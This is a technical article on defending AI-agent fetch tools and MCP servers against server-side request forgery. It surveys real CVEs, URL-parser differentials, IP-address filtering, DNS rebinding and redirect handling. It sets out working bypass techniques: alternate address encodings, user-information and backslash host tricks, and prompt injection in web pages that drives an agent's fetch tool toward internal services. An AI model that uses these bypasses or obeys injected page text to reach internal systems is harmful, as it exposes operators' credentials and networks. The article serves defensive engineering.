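The advisory's text rated the flaw 9.9 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-40175* (2026) shows that the official record began with a score of 10.0. The score fell to 4.8 on April 16, six days after publication, according to the timeline in vuln.today's *Node.js CVE-2026-40175* (2026).

Both scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that combines answers to a fixed set of questions. Both ratings assume that the attacker can work over a network and needs no account and no action by a user. The answers to the other five questions changed:

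| Question | April 10 | April 16 |
|---|---|---|
| How complex is the attack? | Low | High |
| Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No |
| How much confidential data could leak? | High | Low |
| How much could the attacker alter? | High | Low |
| How much could the attacker disrupt? | High | None |
| Score | 10.0 | 4.8 |

The objections to the first rating were mostly about whether the attack could work, which belongs under complexity. Yet changing only the complexity rating would have lowered the score to 9.0, which is still critical. Most of the drop came from lower estimates of harm, which are harder to defend because if an application met all the conditions and an attacker obtained its cloud credentials, the damage could be as serious as at Capital One. CISA's assessment from May, included in MITRE's *Axios has Unrestricted Cloud Metadata Exfiltration via Header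 Injection Chain* (2026), still rates the technical impact as "total". It also notes that a proof of concept exists and that attackers could not readily automate the attack.

Scores for similar flaws can also be inconsistent. Intruder lists the flaw in the five Axios settings with low complexity and a score of 9.1, even though it too requires prototype pollution in another library. An operator who compared only the two final scores would correctly fix that flaw first, but wouldn't learn why from the scores.

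Corrections also spread unevenly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40175* (2026) gives "Critical (CVSS 9.9)" in the description but a score of 4.8 on the same page. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40175* (2026) has an entry dated April 10 with the original 10.0, while Debian's *CVE-2026-40175* calls the vulnerability a "Minor issue". The official description also gives 0.3.1 as a fixed version, but the list of affected versions shows that the fix for the older series is in 0.31.0.

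It helps operators to know whether their application replaces the standard adapter, sends requests through a permissive proxy, or uses another library with a pollution flaw. Upgrading is worthwhile in any case. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the patched Axios rejects header values containing a carriage return or line feed before sending the request. That should protect custom adapters that use Axios's normal header code. Operators should upgrade past 1.15.2, since that version still had the header route from May.

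The Mozilla and Axios cases both support checking at more than one layer. Mozilla's developers validated email addresses and relied on Node.js to escape anything dangerous in a path, but Node.js introduced the line breaks after its own check. On one of the three routes, only the proxy prevented an attack. Axios had no check of its own, but Node.js caught the line breaks. A developer who tested only one layer could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole application.

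Layers are less useful when each developer expects another to do the checking. Axios left header validation to Node.js, while the Node.js team, in its reply to r3verii, said libraries were responsible for later changes to the path. The developer of a fetch tool can check whether that tool blocks line breaks by testing any adapter and proxy along with the library. The operator should separately confirm that the machine requires IMDSv2, because an attacker who can use version 1 doesn't need header injection.

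## Scheme validation and reading the URL correctly

The simplest check that a fetch tool can make on a URL is scheme validation, which means accepting only URLs that begin with permitted schemes, usually `http` and `https`. It takes a few lines of code:

```
def check_scheme(url):
    parts = parse_url(url)
    if parts.scheme not in ("http", "https"):
        raise ValueError("scheme not permitted")
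    return parts
```

The function parses the URL, compares its scheme with a short list of allowed schemes, and refuses anything that doesn't match, including text with no scheme. Berners-Lee defines schemes as case-insensitive, so the parser should convert `HTTP` to `http` before the comparison. The comparison should also cover the whole scheme, because a test that looks for `http` anywhere in the text would accept `ftp://www.example.com/http`.

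The check should use the parsed scheme, not the original text. The WHATWG parser removes line breaks from a URL and strips spaces and control characters from both ends, so a search for `file:` at the start of the text would miss a `file` URL with a space in front of it.

### What the check removes

Many programs that developers think of as HTTP clients support other protocols too. The documentation of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, lists 27 schemes that its library, libcurl, can support. A program that uses libcurl can generally open every scheme its copy supports unless the developer restricts them. The documentation for `urllib.request`, Python's built-in module for opening URLs, covers `http`, `https`, `ftp`, `file` and `data`. It recommends a separate package, Requests, for ordinary web use. Requests opens only `http` and `https` unless a developer adds more.

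| Scheme | What the client does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| `file` | Opens a file on the tool's own machine | The model receives settings, keys or source code that no web server offers |
| `ftp` | Downloads from a file server | The tool retrieves documents from a file server inside the network |
| `gopher` | Sends text from the URL to the server almost unchanged | The URL's author writes commands for a service that accepts lines of text, such as Redis |
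| `dict` | Sends a one-line query meant for a dictionary server | The author sends a short command, or learns which program answers on a port |
| `data` | Decodes content held in the URL itself | The author's text reaches the model as if it were a fetched page, without any connection for the tool to check |

An attacker can use `gopher` to get much of what CRLF injection offers without finding a flaw in an HTTP library. The client isn't writing an HTTP request, so a check for line breaks in HTTP headers never runs. A `file` URL doesn't cause a request, so reading a file this way isn't strictly SSRF, but checking the scheme prevents it too. A tool for reading web pages loses very little by refusing all five schemes.

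### Redirects

A web server can answer with a redirect, a reply whose `Location` header gives another URL to open. Many clients follow redirects automatically. If the tool checks only the first URL, whoever runs that site can redirect the tool to a URL it never checked.

According to curl's security notes, a redirect to a `file` URL would make libcurl read or write local files, and an attacker could see the contents if the application returned them. By default, libcurl therefore follows redirects only to HTTP, HTTPS, FTP and FTPS. Fetch tools usually allow only HTTP and HTTPS. If a developer validates the first URL in Python or PHP code but leaves libcurl's own settings unchanged, a redirect can still send the tool to an internal FTP server. Limiting libcurl to HTTP and HTTPS as well prevents this.

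The same omission can defeat a list of permitted hosts. webpack, a program that combines JavaScript files for use on websites, has an experimental feature called `buildHttp` that downloads some of those files from web sources that developers permit in the `allowedUris` setting. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68157* (2026), versions before 5.104.0 checked only the first URL against this list, so a permitted source could redirect the request to an internal service that the build machine could reach.

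To stop redirects from bypassing its URL checks, a fetch tool can turn off automatic redirects and handle each one itself. It reads the `Location` header, combines it with the current URL if it is only a path, repeats every check and gives up after a small number of hops. A tool that drives a full browser also has to check URLs that scripts and frames in a page can open without an HTTP redirect.

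### Falling back to a local file

Tools that process images, audio or documents often accept either a URL or the name of a file. A common way to write this is:

```
def load(source):
    if source.startswith("http"):
        return http_get(source)
    return open(source).read()
```

The function never refuses any input, even though its first branch looks like scheme validation. It treats every string that doesn't start with `http` as a path on the local disk, so an attacker can request a file by supplying its path, without the `file` scheme. If a tool needs to accept both URLs and file paths, separate arguments are safer because the tool can then refuse non-HTTP text in the URL argument and restrict the file argument to one directory.

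### An internal address with a permitted scheme

Scheme validation says nothing about the destination. `http://127.0.0.1/` has a permitted scheme and correct syntax, so it passes.

An MCP server from Apify, which runs a marketplace of programs for collecting web data, had this flaw. Its `get-html-skeleton` tool fetched a page and returned its HTML. OSV's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) explains that the tool called a function, `isValidHttpUrl`, which checked that the text began with `http` or `https` and parsed as a URL. The function did not examine the host name or the address behind it, so loopback, private and link-local addresses all passed, including that of the metadata service. This SSRF was not blind, because the tool returned whatever it fetched. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) rates it 8.7 out of 10.

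VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number, credits Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security with the discovery. Apify removed the tool in version 0.9.12 instead of repairing it. The public record appeared on August 27, 2026, but an advisory from May 19 lists a later version, 0.9.21, as the fix for another flaw. Apify had therefore removed the tool more than three months before a scanner that relies on CVE numbers could have warned anyone still running an old version.

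A scheme check would also have made little difference in PraisonAI, an agent framework. An April 2026 advisory, listed under MITRE's entry for SSRF, describes how anyone could submit a job with a URL for the results, and the server would send a `POST` request to that URL. According to the advisory, the code restricted neither the scheme nor the host. But PraisonAI sent the request with httpx, a Python library that supports only `http` and `https` by default, so the vulnerability came from the missing host check.

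Allowing only `https` gives somewhat more protection. An `https` request to the AWS metadata service fails because the service uses plain HTTP, and many internal pages lack a certificate that the tool would accept. The tool also has to refuse redirects from `https` to `http`. It can no longer fetch public pages available only over HTTP, and an attacker can still scan ports by watching how connections fail. To block internal addresses properly, the tool has to check the numeric IP address.

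### One URL, two hosts

Many tools also compare the URL's host with a list. This fails if the checking code and the fetching code read different hosts from the same URL.

The simplest cases involve user information, the optional part of a URL that comes before an `@` sign. Suppose a tool may read only `http://docs.example.com`, and someone supplies this URL:

```
http://docs.example.com@www.example.org/guide
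```

| Code | What it does | Host it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Tests whether the text starts with `http://docs.example.com` | `docs.example.com` |
| Fetch | Parses the URL and treats everything before `@` as a user name | `www.example.org` |

webpack had this flaw as well. NVD's *CVE-2025-68458*, published in February 2026, describes how a URL could pass the `allowedUris` check as raw text while the request went to another host. The person who reported it used two services on one test machine. webpack fetched a file from the forbidden one, then stored its contents both in the finished bundle and in a cache. The reporter tested version 5.104.0, the release that had just fixed the redirect flaw, and webpack's developers corrected the `@` flaw in 5.104.1.

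The advisory rates the webpack flaw as low severity, partly because an attacker first has to influence the source code that a developer builds. A very similar mistake in Browser Use, a toolkit that lets agents operate a web browser, was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18957* (2025), the toolkit's check dropped the port number by keeping only the text before the first colon, which it treated as the domain. If the URL contained a user name and password, the first colon came between them, so the check compared the user name with the list instead of the domain. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026) warns that attackers could use this to reach services on the agent's own machine. Browser Use fixed the mistake in version 0.1.45.

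Apify's MCP server also used a prefix check, in a tool meant to read only two documentation sites. GCVE's *GHSA-JWP7-WG77-3W9V* (2026) shows that this check could be bypassed without an `@` sign. A test for the prefix `http://docs.example.com` also accepts `http://docs.example.com.example.org/`, which the owner of `example.org` controls. The advisory describes the SSRF risk as limited and prompt injection as the greater concern, because the tool passed the page to the model as if it were trusted documentation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) lists 0.9.21 as the fixed version.

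Ending each permitted prefix with a slash would stop both tricks, since the slash ends the host. But the slash is easy to forget, and it doesn't make prefixes safe for restricting paths. For example, `http://docs.example.com/public/../private` starts with `http://docs.example.com/public/`, but a parser that resolves the `..` changes the path to `/private`.

When Berners-Lee published the URL grammar in 2005, putting misleading text in the user information part of a URL was a known way to deceive people. A passage that Singaravelan quotes from it calls such a URL an attack on the user's preconceptions "rather than an attack on the software itself". The webpack and Browser Use flaws show that software can also misread such URLs. A person who approves an agent's tool calls can make the same mistake, especially if the approval window shows only the start of a long URL.

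### Two standards for URLs

Even code that uses a proper parser can find the wrong host, because there are two main standards for parsing URLs. Berners-Lee's grammar, known as RFC 3986, defines which strings are valid. The WHATWG standard also defines what a browser should do with invalid ones. Its parser stops at many errors but carries on after others, such as a backslash in place of a slash, so a string that one library rejects may be an ordinary URL to another. daniel.haxx.se's *URL Interop* compares the two standards with the behaviour of real software:

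| Feature | RFC 3986 | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|
| Slashes after `http:` | Exactly two | Any number, even none |
| Backslash | Not a separator | Same as a slash in `http` and `https` URLs |
| More than one `@` before the path | The first ends the user information | The last ends it |
| Port number above 65535 | No stated limit | Error |
| IPv4 address | Four decimal numbers | Also shorter forms and other number bases |

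Real software doesn't always follow either standard. If a URL contains two port numbers, for example, some parsers use the first, many use the last and others report an error. *URL Interop* warns that its comparisons may be out of date because the software and the WHATWG standard keep changing, so a developer should test the exact versions in use.

URL parsers treat the backslash differently, which caused two successive flaws in vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM can download images, audio and video from user-supplied URLs, and operators can restrict which hosts are permitted. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* explains that vLLM checked the host with one Python parser and then passed the original text to a library that used another. One parser followed RFC 3986 and the other WHATWG. An attacker could write a URL with two host names separated by a backslash and an `@` sign. A parser that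 treats the backslash as a slash ends the host there and finds the first name, while one that doesn't takes everything before the `@` as user information and finds the second.

The advisory also describes a harm other than data theft. In a cluster of machines running vLLM, an attacker could make the system unstable by sending false performance figures to an internal management service. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.14.1.

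The developers changed the check to use urllib3, the parser behind the library that made the request. But vLLM had a second, asynchronous download function, which can wait for several downloads at once. It used a different HTTP library with a third parser, yarl. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) reports what urllib3 and yarl found, and the disagreement in the first flaw implies the result for the original check:

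| Code | Parser | Host it found |
|---|---|---|
| Original check | urlparse | Second name |
| Ordinary download | urllib3 | First name |
| Check after the fix | urllib3 | First name |
| Asynchronous download | yarl | Second name |

After the fix, an attacker could get past the check on asynchronous downloads by putting the permitted host first in the URL and the real destination second. The original check would apparently have found the same host in this URL as yarl, so the fix may have created the mismatch. OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) disclosed the second flaw in March, and version 0.17.0 corrected it.

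### Parse once and build from the same parts

In all these cases, the check examined one reading of the URL and the request used another. Choosing a better parser for the check helps only until someone changes the HTTP library or adds a second download function. The more reliable rule is to parse the URL once, check the parsed parts, and build the request from those same parts:

```
def prepare(url):
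    parts = parse_url(url)
    if parts.scheme not in ("http", "https"):
        raise ValueError("scheme not permitted")
    if parts.username or parts.password:
        raise ValueError("user information not permitted")
    if parts.port not in (None, 80, 443):
        raise ValueError("port not permitted")
    if not is_plain_host(parts.host):
        raise ValueError("unexpected character in host")
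    return build_url(parts.scheme, parts.host, parts.port,
                     parts.path, parts.query)
```

The tool discards the original text and passes only the rebuilt URL to the HTTP library. Most libraries will parse that URL again, but it no longer contains anything that two parsers would parse differently. In the vLLM case, a parser that returned the first host would have put the backslash and everything after it into the path, where urllib3 encodes the backslash as `%5C`, so any parser would then return the first host from the rebuilt URL. A parser that returned the second host would also have returned a user name, and the function would have rejected the URL.

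The `is_plain_host` check is necessary because some parsers split a URL without validating the pieces. It should reject characters that don't belong in a host, such as backslashes, spaces and percent signs. A missing port is acceptable because the scheme has a default.

A tool loses little functionality by refusing URLs that contain user information. Berners-Lee discouraged passwords in URLs and allowed applications to reject them. A tool that needs to log in to a site can take the password from its own settings and send it in a header, so the model never handles it.

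The rule also applies when a program builds a URL by joining text. Programs in Apify's marketplace are called Actors, and an Actor's publisher can specify the path at which it offers its own MCP tools. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50143* (2026) describes how Apify's MCP server added this path to the end of a trusted address. Adding the "path" `@www.example.org/` to `http://tools.example.com` turns the trusted host into a user name and sends the request to `www.example.org`. The server attached the user's Apify token to that request, so a malicious publisher could collect tokens from anyone who used the Actor or merely looked up its details. With a token, the publisher could read stored data and run programs at the user's expense. Setting the path through a URL library, or comparing the finished URL's host with the trusted one, would have prevented this. Apify fixed the flaw in version 0.10.11.

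Parsing once would not have prevented CVE-2026-81093, where both the check and the fetch found the same internal host and nothing objected to it.

### Permitted and forbidden lists

*A10:2021* (2021), from the security nonprofit OWASP, recommends using lists of permitted schemes, ports and destinations, and advises against relying on lists of forbidden ones or on regular expressions. For a fetch tool, this advice works better for some parts of the URL than for others.

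An allowlist suits schemes well because two entries, http and https, cover nearly everything a web reader needs. A blocklist for libcurl would need 25 entries and constant updating. The curl documentation warns that a program that enables all protocols may gain new ones in a later version.

A list of permitted ports is nearly as easy to add. Limiting the tool to ports 80 and 443 keeps it away from most databases and many development servers, and makes port scanning much less useful. But it also blocks the few public sites on other ports, and it does not protect internal pages on port 80, where the metadata service listens.

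Whether to limit a tool to a list of permitted hosts depends on what the tool is for. A tool that reads one product's documentation or calls one weather service should have such a list, and the whole host should have to match an entry. If subdomains are acceptable, the host must equal `example.com` or end in `.example.com`. Without the leading dot, the check would also accept `notexample.com`. Listing a host means trusting everything on it, so sites where strangers can post pages are poor choices, as are internal servers the agent doesn't need.

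A general fetch tool can't use a list of allowed hosts, because it has to open pages that nobody chose in advance. A list of forbidden host names is a weak substitute, because an attacker can register a new domain and point it at an internal address in minutes. Internal address ranges are few and published, so the tool has to check the numeric address that the name resolves to against a list of forbidden ranges.

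## Address filtering and keeping the checked address in use

Address filtering allows or blocks the fetch tool's connection based on the destination's numeric IP address. Unlike a check on the URL's text, it can catch an ordinary-looking domain name that resolves to an internal address. Some tools lack it even though their code appears to validate URLs. In all versions of the open-source agent nanobot before 0.3.0, the `_validate_url()` function failed to block internal addresses, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-92576* (2026). Large companies have also had SSRF flaws in their MCP servers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*.

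### The filter step by step

A complete filter does the following for every URL:

1. Take the host from the parsed URL. If it is a name, look it up with the same operating-system function that the HTTP library uses.
2. Collect every address in the answer, both IPv4 and IPv6. If there are none, refuse the URL.
3. Convert each address to a standard form: 4 bytes for IPv4 or 16 bytes for IPv6. If an IPv6 address contains an IPv4 address, extract that too.
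4. Refuse the URL if any of the addresses is not publicly routable.
5. Connect to one of the addresses that passed, without looking up the name again.
6. If the server answers with a redirect, start again from the beginning with the new URL, and give up after a few redirects.

The filter has to check every address that DNS returns for a name, because HTTP libraries often try another address if the first does not respond. A filter that checks only IPv4 addresses would miss an internal IPv6 address for the same name.

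A filter could instead discard the forbidden addresses and connect to one of the rest, which is equally safe if the tool connects to the address it checked. But refusing the whole URL should rarely block a legitimate site, because public websites have little reason to list an internal address beside a public one. Refusal also still protects the tool if other code later picks a different address from the list.

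FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP, includes a filter of this kind for the documents it downloads during logins. The filter accepts only `https`, looks up the host's addresses, checks them, and connects directly to one that passed. It does not follow redirects, and by default it reads no more than 5 kilobytes. Those limits suit short login documents, but a tool for reading web pages needs a higher size limit and usually has to follow redirects.

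### Which addresses to refuse

IANA's register of special-purpose IPv4 blocks and its IPv6 counterpart, IANA (2006), both show whether each block is "globally reachable", meaning that routers may forward traffic to it beyond one organization's network. The table lists the blocks that a fetch tool should refuse, including the multicast blocks, which are not in these registers.

| Block | Use | Reason to refuse it |
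|---|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0/8 and `::` | "This network" or no address | On many systems, a connection to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine itself |
| 127.0.0.0/8 and `::1` | Loopback | Leads to programs on the tool's own machine |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12 and `fc00::/7` | Private networks | Leads to other machines in the operator's network |
| 169.254.0.0/16 and `fe80::/10` | Link-local | Includes the metadata service |
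| 100.64.0.0/10 | Shared address space | Internet providers, some clouds and some VPNs use it for internal machines |
| 198.18.0.0/15 and `2001:2::/48` | Benchmarking | Leads to test equipment inside a network |
| 192.0.0.0/24 | Protocol assignments | Serves internet protocols, not websites |
| 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24, 203.0.113.0/24, `2001:db8::/32` and `3fff::/20` | Documentation | No public site uses these, but a local network might |
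| 224.0.0.0/4 and `ff00::/8` | Multicast | Addresses a group of machines, not a website |
| 240.0.0.0/4 | Reserved, including broadcast | No public site uses it |
| `::ffff:0:0/96` | IPv4-mapped | Contains an IPv4 address, which may be internal |
| `64:ff9b::/96` and `64:ff9b:1::/48` | Translation to IPv4 | Same |
| `2001::/32` and `2002::/16` | Teredo and 6to4, two older ways to carry IPv6 over IPv4 | Same |

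A filter that relied only on the "globally reachable" column would miss some addresses it should block. FastMCP uses Python's `is_global` property, which checks nearly the same thing, and according to FastMCP's documentation, it needed a separate check for multicast addresses.

IANA also lists `64:ff9b::/96` as globally reachable. Machines on IPv6-only networks use this block to contact IPv4 sites. A NAT64 translator reads the last four bytes of the address as an IPv4 address and forwards the traffic there. If those bytes encode a private address, the traffic may reach a private machine. IANA does not classify Teredo and 6to4 addresses as either globally reachable or not.

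*Day 14* (wycats, 2026) describes the address filter in a product that saves web pages for its users. The filter has thirteen rules for IPv4, but wycats warns that they are effectively useless if the filter doesn't also cover IPv4-mapped, NAT64 and 6to4 addresses.

The rule for IPv6 can be shorter. All ordinary public addresses currently come from `2000::/3`, so a filter can accept only that block and refuse four smaller ones inside it: `2001::/23`, `2001:db8::/32`, `2002::/16` and `3fff::/20`. This covers every IPv6 entry in the table. It also needs fewer updates, because it already refuses any new special-purpose block outside `2000::/3`. IANA created one such block, `5f00::/16`, in April 2024, and a filter with an older list of forbidden blocks would treat it as public. On a network with a NAT64 translator, the filter has to make an exception for `64:ff9b::/96` and apply the IPv4 rules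 to the last four bytes of the address.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance has a shorter list, which includes the loopback, private and link-local blocks and their IPv6 counterparts, but not 100.64.0.0/10. The VPN service Tailscale gives its customers' machines addresses in that block, so an agent on a laptop could follow the list exactly and still reach those machines. The coding agent Codeep began blocking the range only in September 2026, according to its *v3.3.3* (2026).

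Registers of special-purpose addresses do not cover internal services that have public addresses. For example, virtual machines on Microsoft Azure can contact a platform service at 168.63.129.16, which is not in any special-purpose block. Many companies also have servers that have public addresses but accept connections only from the company's own network. Operators have to add such addresses to the filter themselves.

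### Why comparing text fails

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, and four decimal numbers separated by dots are only one way to write it. All of these can refer to the same loopback address:

| Notation | Example |
|---|---|
| Four decimal numbers | `127.0.0.1` |
| Shortened | `127.1` |
| One decimal number | `2130706433` |
| One hexadecimal number | `0x7f000001` |
| First part in octal (base 8) | `0177.0.0.1` |
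| Inside IPv6, with dots | `::ffff:127.0.0.1` |
| Inside IPv6, in hexadecimal | `::ffff:7f00:1` |

The long decimal number is 127 × 256³ + 1. A filter that searches the URL for `127.0.0.1` catches the two rows that contain this text but misses the other five and the millions of other addresses in the loopback block. An alternative notation could also get past Pydantic AI's first fix.

A filter that parses addresses by hand can interpret them differently from the HTTP library. A leading zero traditionally marks an octal number, so `0177` means 127, but some parsers read it as decimal 177. A filter that reads `0177.0.0.1` as the public address 177.0.0.1 would approve a URL that the HTTP library then opens at 127.0.0.1. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises developers not to write their own IP validation, because custom parsers often miss such encodings.

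The WHATWG parser converts the unusual IPv4 notations to four decimal numbers, which helps any filter that runs after it. But when an IPv4 address is inside an IPv6 address, the parser rewrites it in hexadecimal, and this defeated the filter in auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* explains that the filter blocked `127.0.0.1` and `::1`. It also removed the prefix `::ffff:` and tested whether the rest was an IPv4 address. The parser in Node.js had already changed `127.0.0.1` to `7f00:1`, so the test did not recognize it as an IPv4 address and the filter let it through. GitLab rates the flaw 7.4 out of 10 and lists version 3.0.2 as the fix.

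The developer of auth-fetch-mcp had evidently thought of IPv4-mapped addresses, and the function could have passed a test that called it directly with the dotted form. The flaw appears only when the test starts with a complete URL. Codeep had the same flaw and fixed it by classifying addresses by their bytes. Both IPv6 notations in the table produce the same 16 bytes (ten zeros, two 255s, then 127, 0, 0 and 1), so the notation no longer affects the filter's result.

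### When a filter finds nothing to object to

mcp-fetch, another MCP server, had a filter that failed because of a pair of brackets. URLs put brackets around an IPv6 address to separate it from the port number. VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery* describes what happened to the URL `http://[::1]/`:

1. The URL parser returned the host as `[::1]`, with the brackets.
2. The filter asked a library function whether this was an IP address. Because of the brackets, the function said no, so the filter skipped its checks for private addresses.
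3. The filter treated `[::1]` as a domain name and looked it up. No such name exists, so it got no addresses.
4. None of the addresses in the empty list was forbidden, so the filter approved the URL.
5. The HTTP client removed the brackets and connected to the loopback address.

Removing the brackets earlier would have fixed only part of the problem, because the filter also had no rule for the prefix `::ffff:`. An attacker could have used an IPv4-mapped address to reach any internal IPv4 service, including the metadata service.

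The more general mistake was approving a URL when the lookup had returned nothing. If the filter had refused such URLs, the brackets would have prevented the tool from opening any URL with a literal IPv6 address, which is a bug but not a vulnerability. A filter should approve a URL only after finding at least one address and confirming that every address is public.

mcp-fetch's developers had taken SSRF seriously. Glama's *RELEASE NOTES v1.5.1* (2025) announced "Strong SSRF and DoS protections", including blocked address ranges, checks on DNS answers and validation of up to three redirects. VulnCheck lists all versions up to 1.6.3 as affected, so the flaw was there when the developers made that announcement.

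### CVE-2026-141591

A different server with a similar name, mcp-fetch-server, has had two filters fail. *CVE Vulnerability Report* explains the earlier failure, CVE-2025-65513. The server called a function, `is_ip_private()`, that expected a host name or an IP address, but it passed the function the whole URL:

```
if (is_ip_private(url)) {
```

A URL such as `http://192.168.1.1/` is not an IP address, so the function always classified it as not private. The filter therefore never blocked anything, which one test with a private address would have shown. According to Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025), the flaw became public on December 9, 2025 and affected versions before 1.1.0.

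The later flaw, CVE-2026-141591, first appears in version 1.1.0, the release that fixed the earlier flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on December 2, 2026, locates it in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. Their names suggest that the server now checked the address behind a host name as well as the URL.

VulnCheck scored the flaw 9.2 out of 10 under the current version of CVSS and 8.6 under the previous one. Both scores reflect an attack that needs no account and no user action. The attacker could read confidential data from the server and from other systems but could not change anything. OffSeq had found no public exploit code and no reports of attacks when the record appeared.

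Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw. Operators who upgraded to 1.1.0 because of the first flaw need to upgrade again. Since the server's filter has failed twice, they should also test the new version themselves.

### DNS rebinding

A filter can classify every address correctly and still fail if the tool looks up the domain name twice, once to check the address and once to connect. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who runs the domain's DNS server changes the address it returns between the two lookups.

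In this example, 192.0.2.10 stands for an ordinary public address, although a real filter would refuse it because it belongs to a documentation block.

| Time | What happens | Address of `www.example.org` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The filter looks up the name | 192.0.2.10 |
| 20 ms | The filter finds that the address is public and approves the URL | 192.0.2.10 |
| 21 ms | The HTTP library receives the URL and looks up the name again | 127.0.0.1 |
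| 40 ms | The library connects to the tool's own machine and sends the request | 127.0.0.1 |

Every DNS answer includes a limit on how long other programs may reuse it. The attacker sets this limit to zero seconds, so the second lookup goes back to the attacker's server. The server can give one address to the first query and another to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to time a change to the record precisely. Some DNS caches keep answers past the limit, which makes the attack less reliable, but the attacker can try again.

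In an agent, the gap can be much longer than in the example. If the agent checks the URL when the model proposes a tool call and then waits for a person to approve it, several minutes may pass before the second lookup. Checking the name again just before the request shortens the gap but does not close it, because the HTTP library still does its own lookup.

Developers sometimes know about the gap and leave it open. In LM Studio's *src / util / urlGuard.ts*, the source code of a filter in an agent plug-in, a comment describes DNS rebinding as a "residual gap". The plug-in looks up each host and checks the address returned, but according to the comment, closing the gap would require forcing the HTTP library to use that same address.

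An `https` URL limits the damage. The internal service cannot authenticate as `www.example.org`, so the tool should close the connection before sending the request. The attacker may still learn that something is listening on that port. With `http`, the tool cannot tell from the protocol that it has reached the wrong machine.

### Connecting to the checked address

The tool can close the gap by looking up the name once and connecting to the address that passed the check, a technique known as DNS pinning. The obvious way to do this is to replace the name in the URL with the address, but this causes two problems:

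- The `Host` header would contain the address, so a server with many sites would not know which one the tool wants.
- In an `https` connection, the client tells the server which site it wants, and the server answers with a certificate for that name. If the tool asks for an address, the server may send the wrong certificate, and the tool will reject it.

Turning off certificate checks would make the certificate error go away, but it would also let anyone on the route between the tool and the site read or change the page.

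The tool should instead use the address only for the connection and keep the original name for everything else:

```
def fetch_once(url):
    parts = parse_and_check(url)
    addresses = look_up_all(parts.host)
    if not addresses:
        raise ValueError("no address found")
    if not all(is_public(a) for a in addresses):
        raise ValueError("address not permitted")
    return send_request(
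        connect_to=addresses[0],
        port=parts.port,
        host_header=parts.host,
        certificate_name=parts.host,
        path=parts.path_and_query,
        follow_redirects=False,
        use_proxy=False)
```

In the rebinding example, this function would connect to 192.0.2.10. Later changes to the attacker's DNS answer would not affect the connection, because the tool would not look up the name again. If the connection fails and the tool retries, it has to use another address from the checked list instead of starting a new lookup.

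Unlike some HTTP libraries, curl has a separate setting for the address. *SSRF Protection*, from the documentation of the PHP framework Nette, shows how to use it. Nette's validator returns the addresses that passed, and the developer gives them to curl as the only ones to use for that host. The URL keeps its original hostname, so the `Host` header and the certificate check work as usual. Nette's example sets the addresses for port 443 only. A tool that also accepts `http` has to set them for port 80 too, or curl will look up the name itself when it opens an `http` URL.

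A Rust filter on Docs.rs also returns the checked addresses, but an empty list means that the operator has turned the filter off, so the program may connect. In Nette, an empty list means that the URL is unsafe, so a developer used to one library could easily misread the other's result.

### Checking inside the connection routine

Another way to close the gap is to put the filter in the routine that the HTTP library calls to open connections. The routine looks up the name once, checks the addresses and connects to one of them. The library still handles the `Host` header and the certificate as usual because only the connection routine has changed.

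Hungerford (2025) proposed a change to the fetch server that the MCP project publishes as a reference for other developers. The server would block private addresses by default and look up host names at the level of the socket, the operating system's end of a network connection.

The two approaches are equally strong against rebinding, but they fail in different ways. Having the caller pass in the checked address works only if every piece of code that makes requests does so. Developers could miss one, as vLLM's did when they corrected one download function and overlooked another. A filter in the connection routine covers every request made through that HTTP client, including retries and automatic redirects.

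A filter placed only in the lookup function may miss URLs with literal IP addresses. Node.js, for example, doesn't call the lookup function if the host is already an IP address, so `http://127.0.0.1/` would bypass the filter. The filter has to check the final address just before the connection opens. It also protects only the client it is installed in, so it doesn't cover a library that uses its own client.

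Socket's *fetch mcp* describes an MCP server that combines these approaches. The server looks up the hostname once for each redirect, checks every address, and passes the verified one to the part of the HTTP library that opens connections.

If a library allows neither approach, the tool may still be able to get the connected address from the operating system and check it before sending any data. Closing the connection if the address is blocked stops the request, but the attacker may be able to tell that the connection succeeded, so port scanning remains possible.

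### Redirects

Automatic redirects can bypass a filter that runs only before the request. Codeep's `fetch_url` tool checked the URL the model requested but let curl follow redirects unchecked. A public page could redirect curl to loopback, the metadata service or the user's home network, and the tool returned the response to the model. The tool ran without asking the user to confirm, so a prompt injection in a web page or file was enough to start the attack.

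Codeep also had a feature that checked redirects only at the end of the chain, after requesting every page in between. If one of those pages was on an internal service, the filter could at best keep the contents from the model, but it could not undo the request. Since version 3.3.3, Codeep has followed redirects itself, checked each address before connecting, and allowed 30 seconds for the whole chain.

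Developers can easily forget to repeat the check for each redirect when redirects and first requests are handled by separate code. According to VulnCheck's *mcp-use Inspector Proxy Server-Side Request Forgery via Caller-Supplied Target URL*, the inspector in mcp-use, a toolkit for building MCP software, neither checked the host of the first URL nor repeated its other validation after a redirect. *Safe Fetch MCP Server* repeats the check by sending every redirect through the same code as the original request.

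A library's built-in protection can fail too. curl_cffi, a Python library based on curl, has a "safe" setting for redirects. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-144579* (2026), published on December 4, reports that attackers could bypass its SSRF protection in versions 0.15.0 to 0.17.0, and gives the flaw a severity of 9.2. Handling redirects in the tool's own code takes more work, but it lets the developer test every step.

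A tool that follows redirects must also control which headers it sends to the next site. The server that Socket describes removes the `Authorization` header, which may contain a password or token, when a redirect leads to a different site. Address filtering would not prevent the header from leaking, because the new site may have a public address.

### Proxies that do their own lookup

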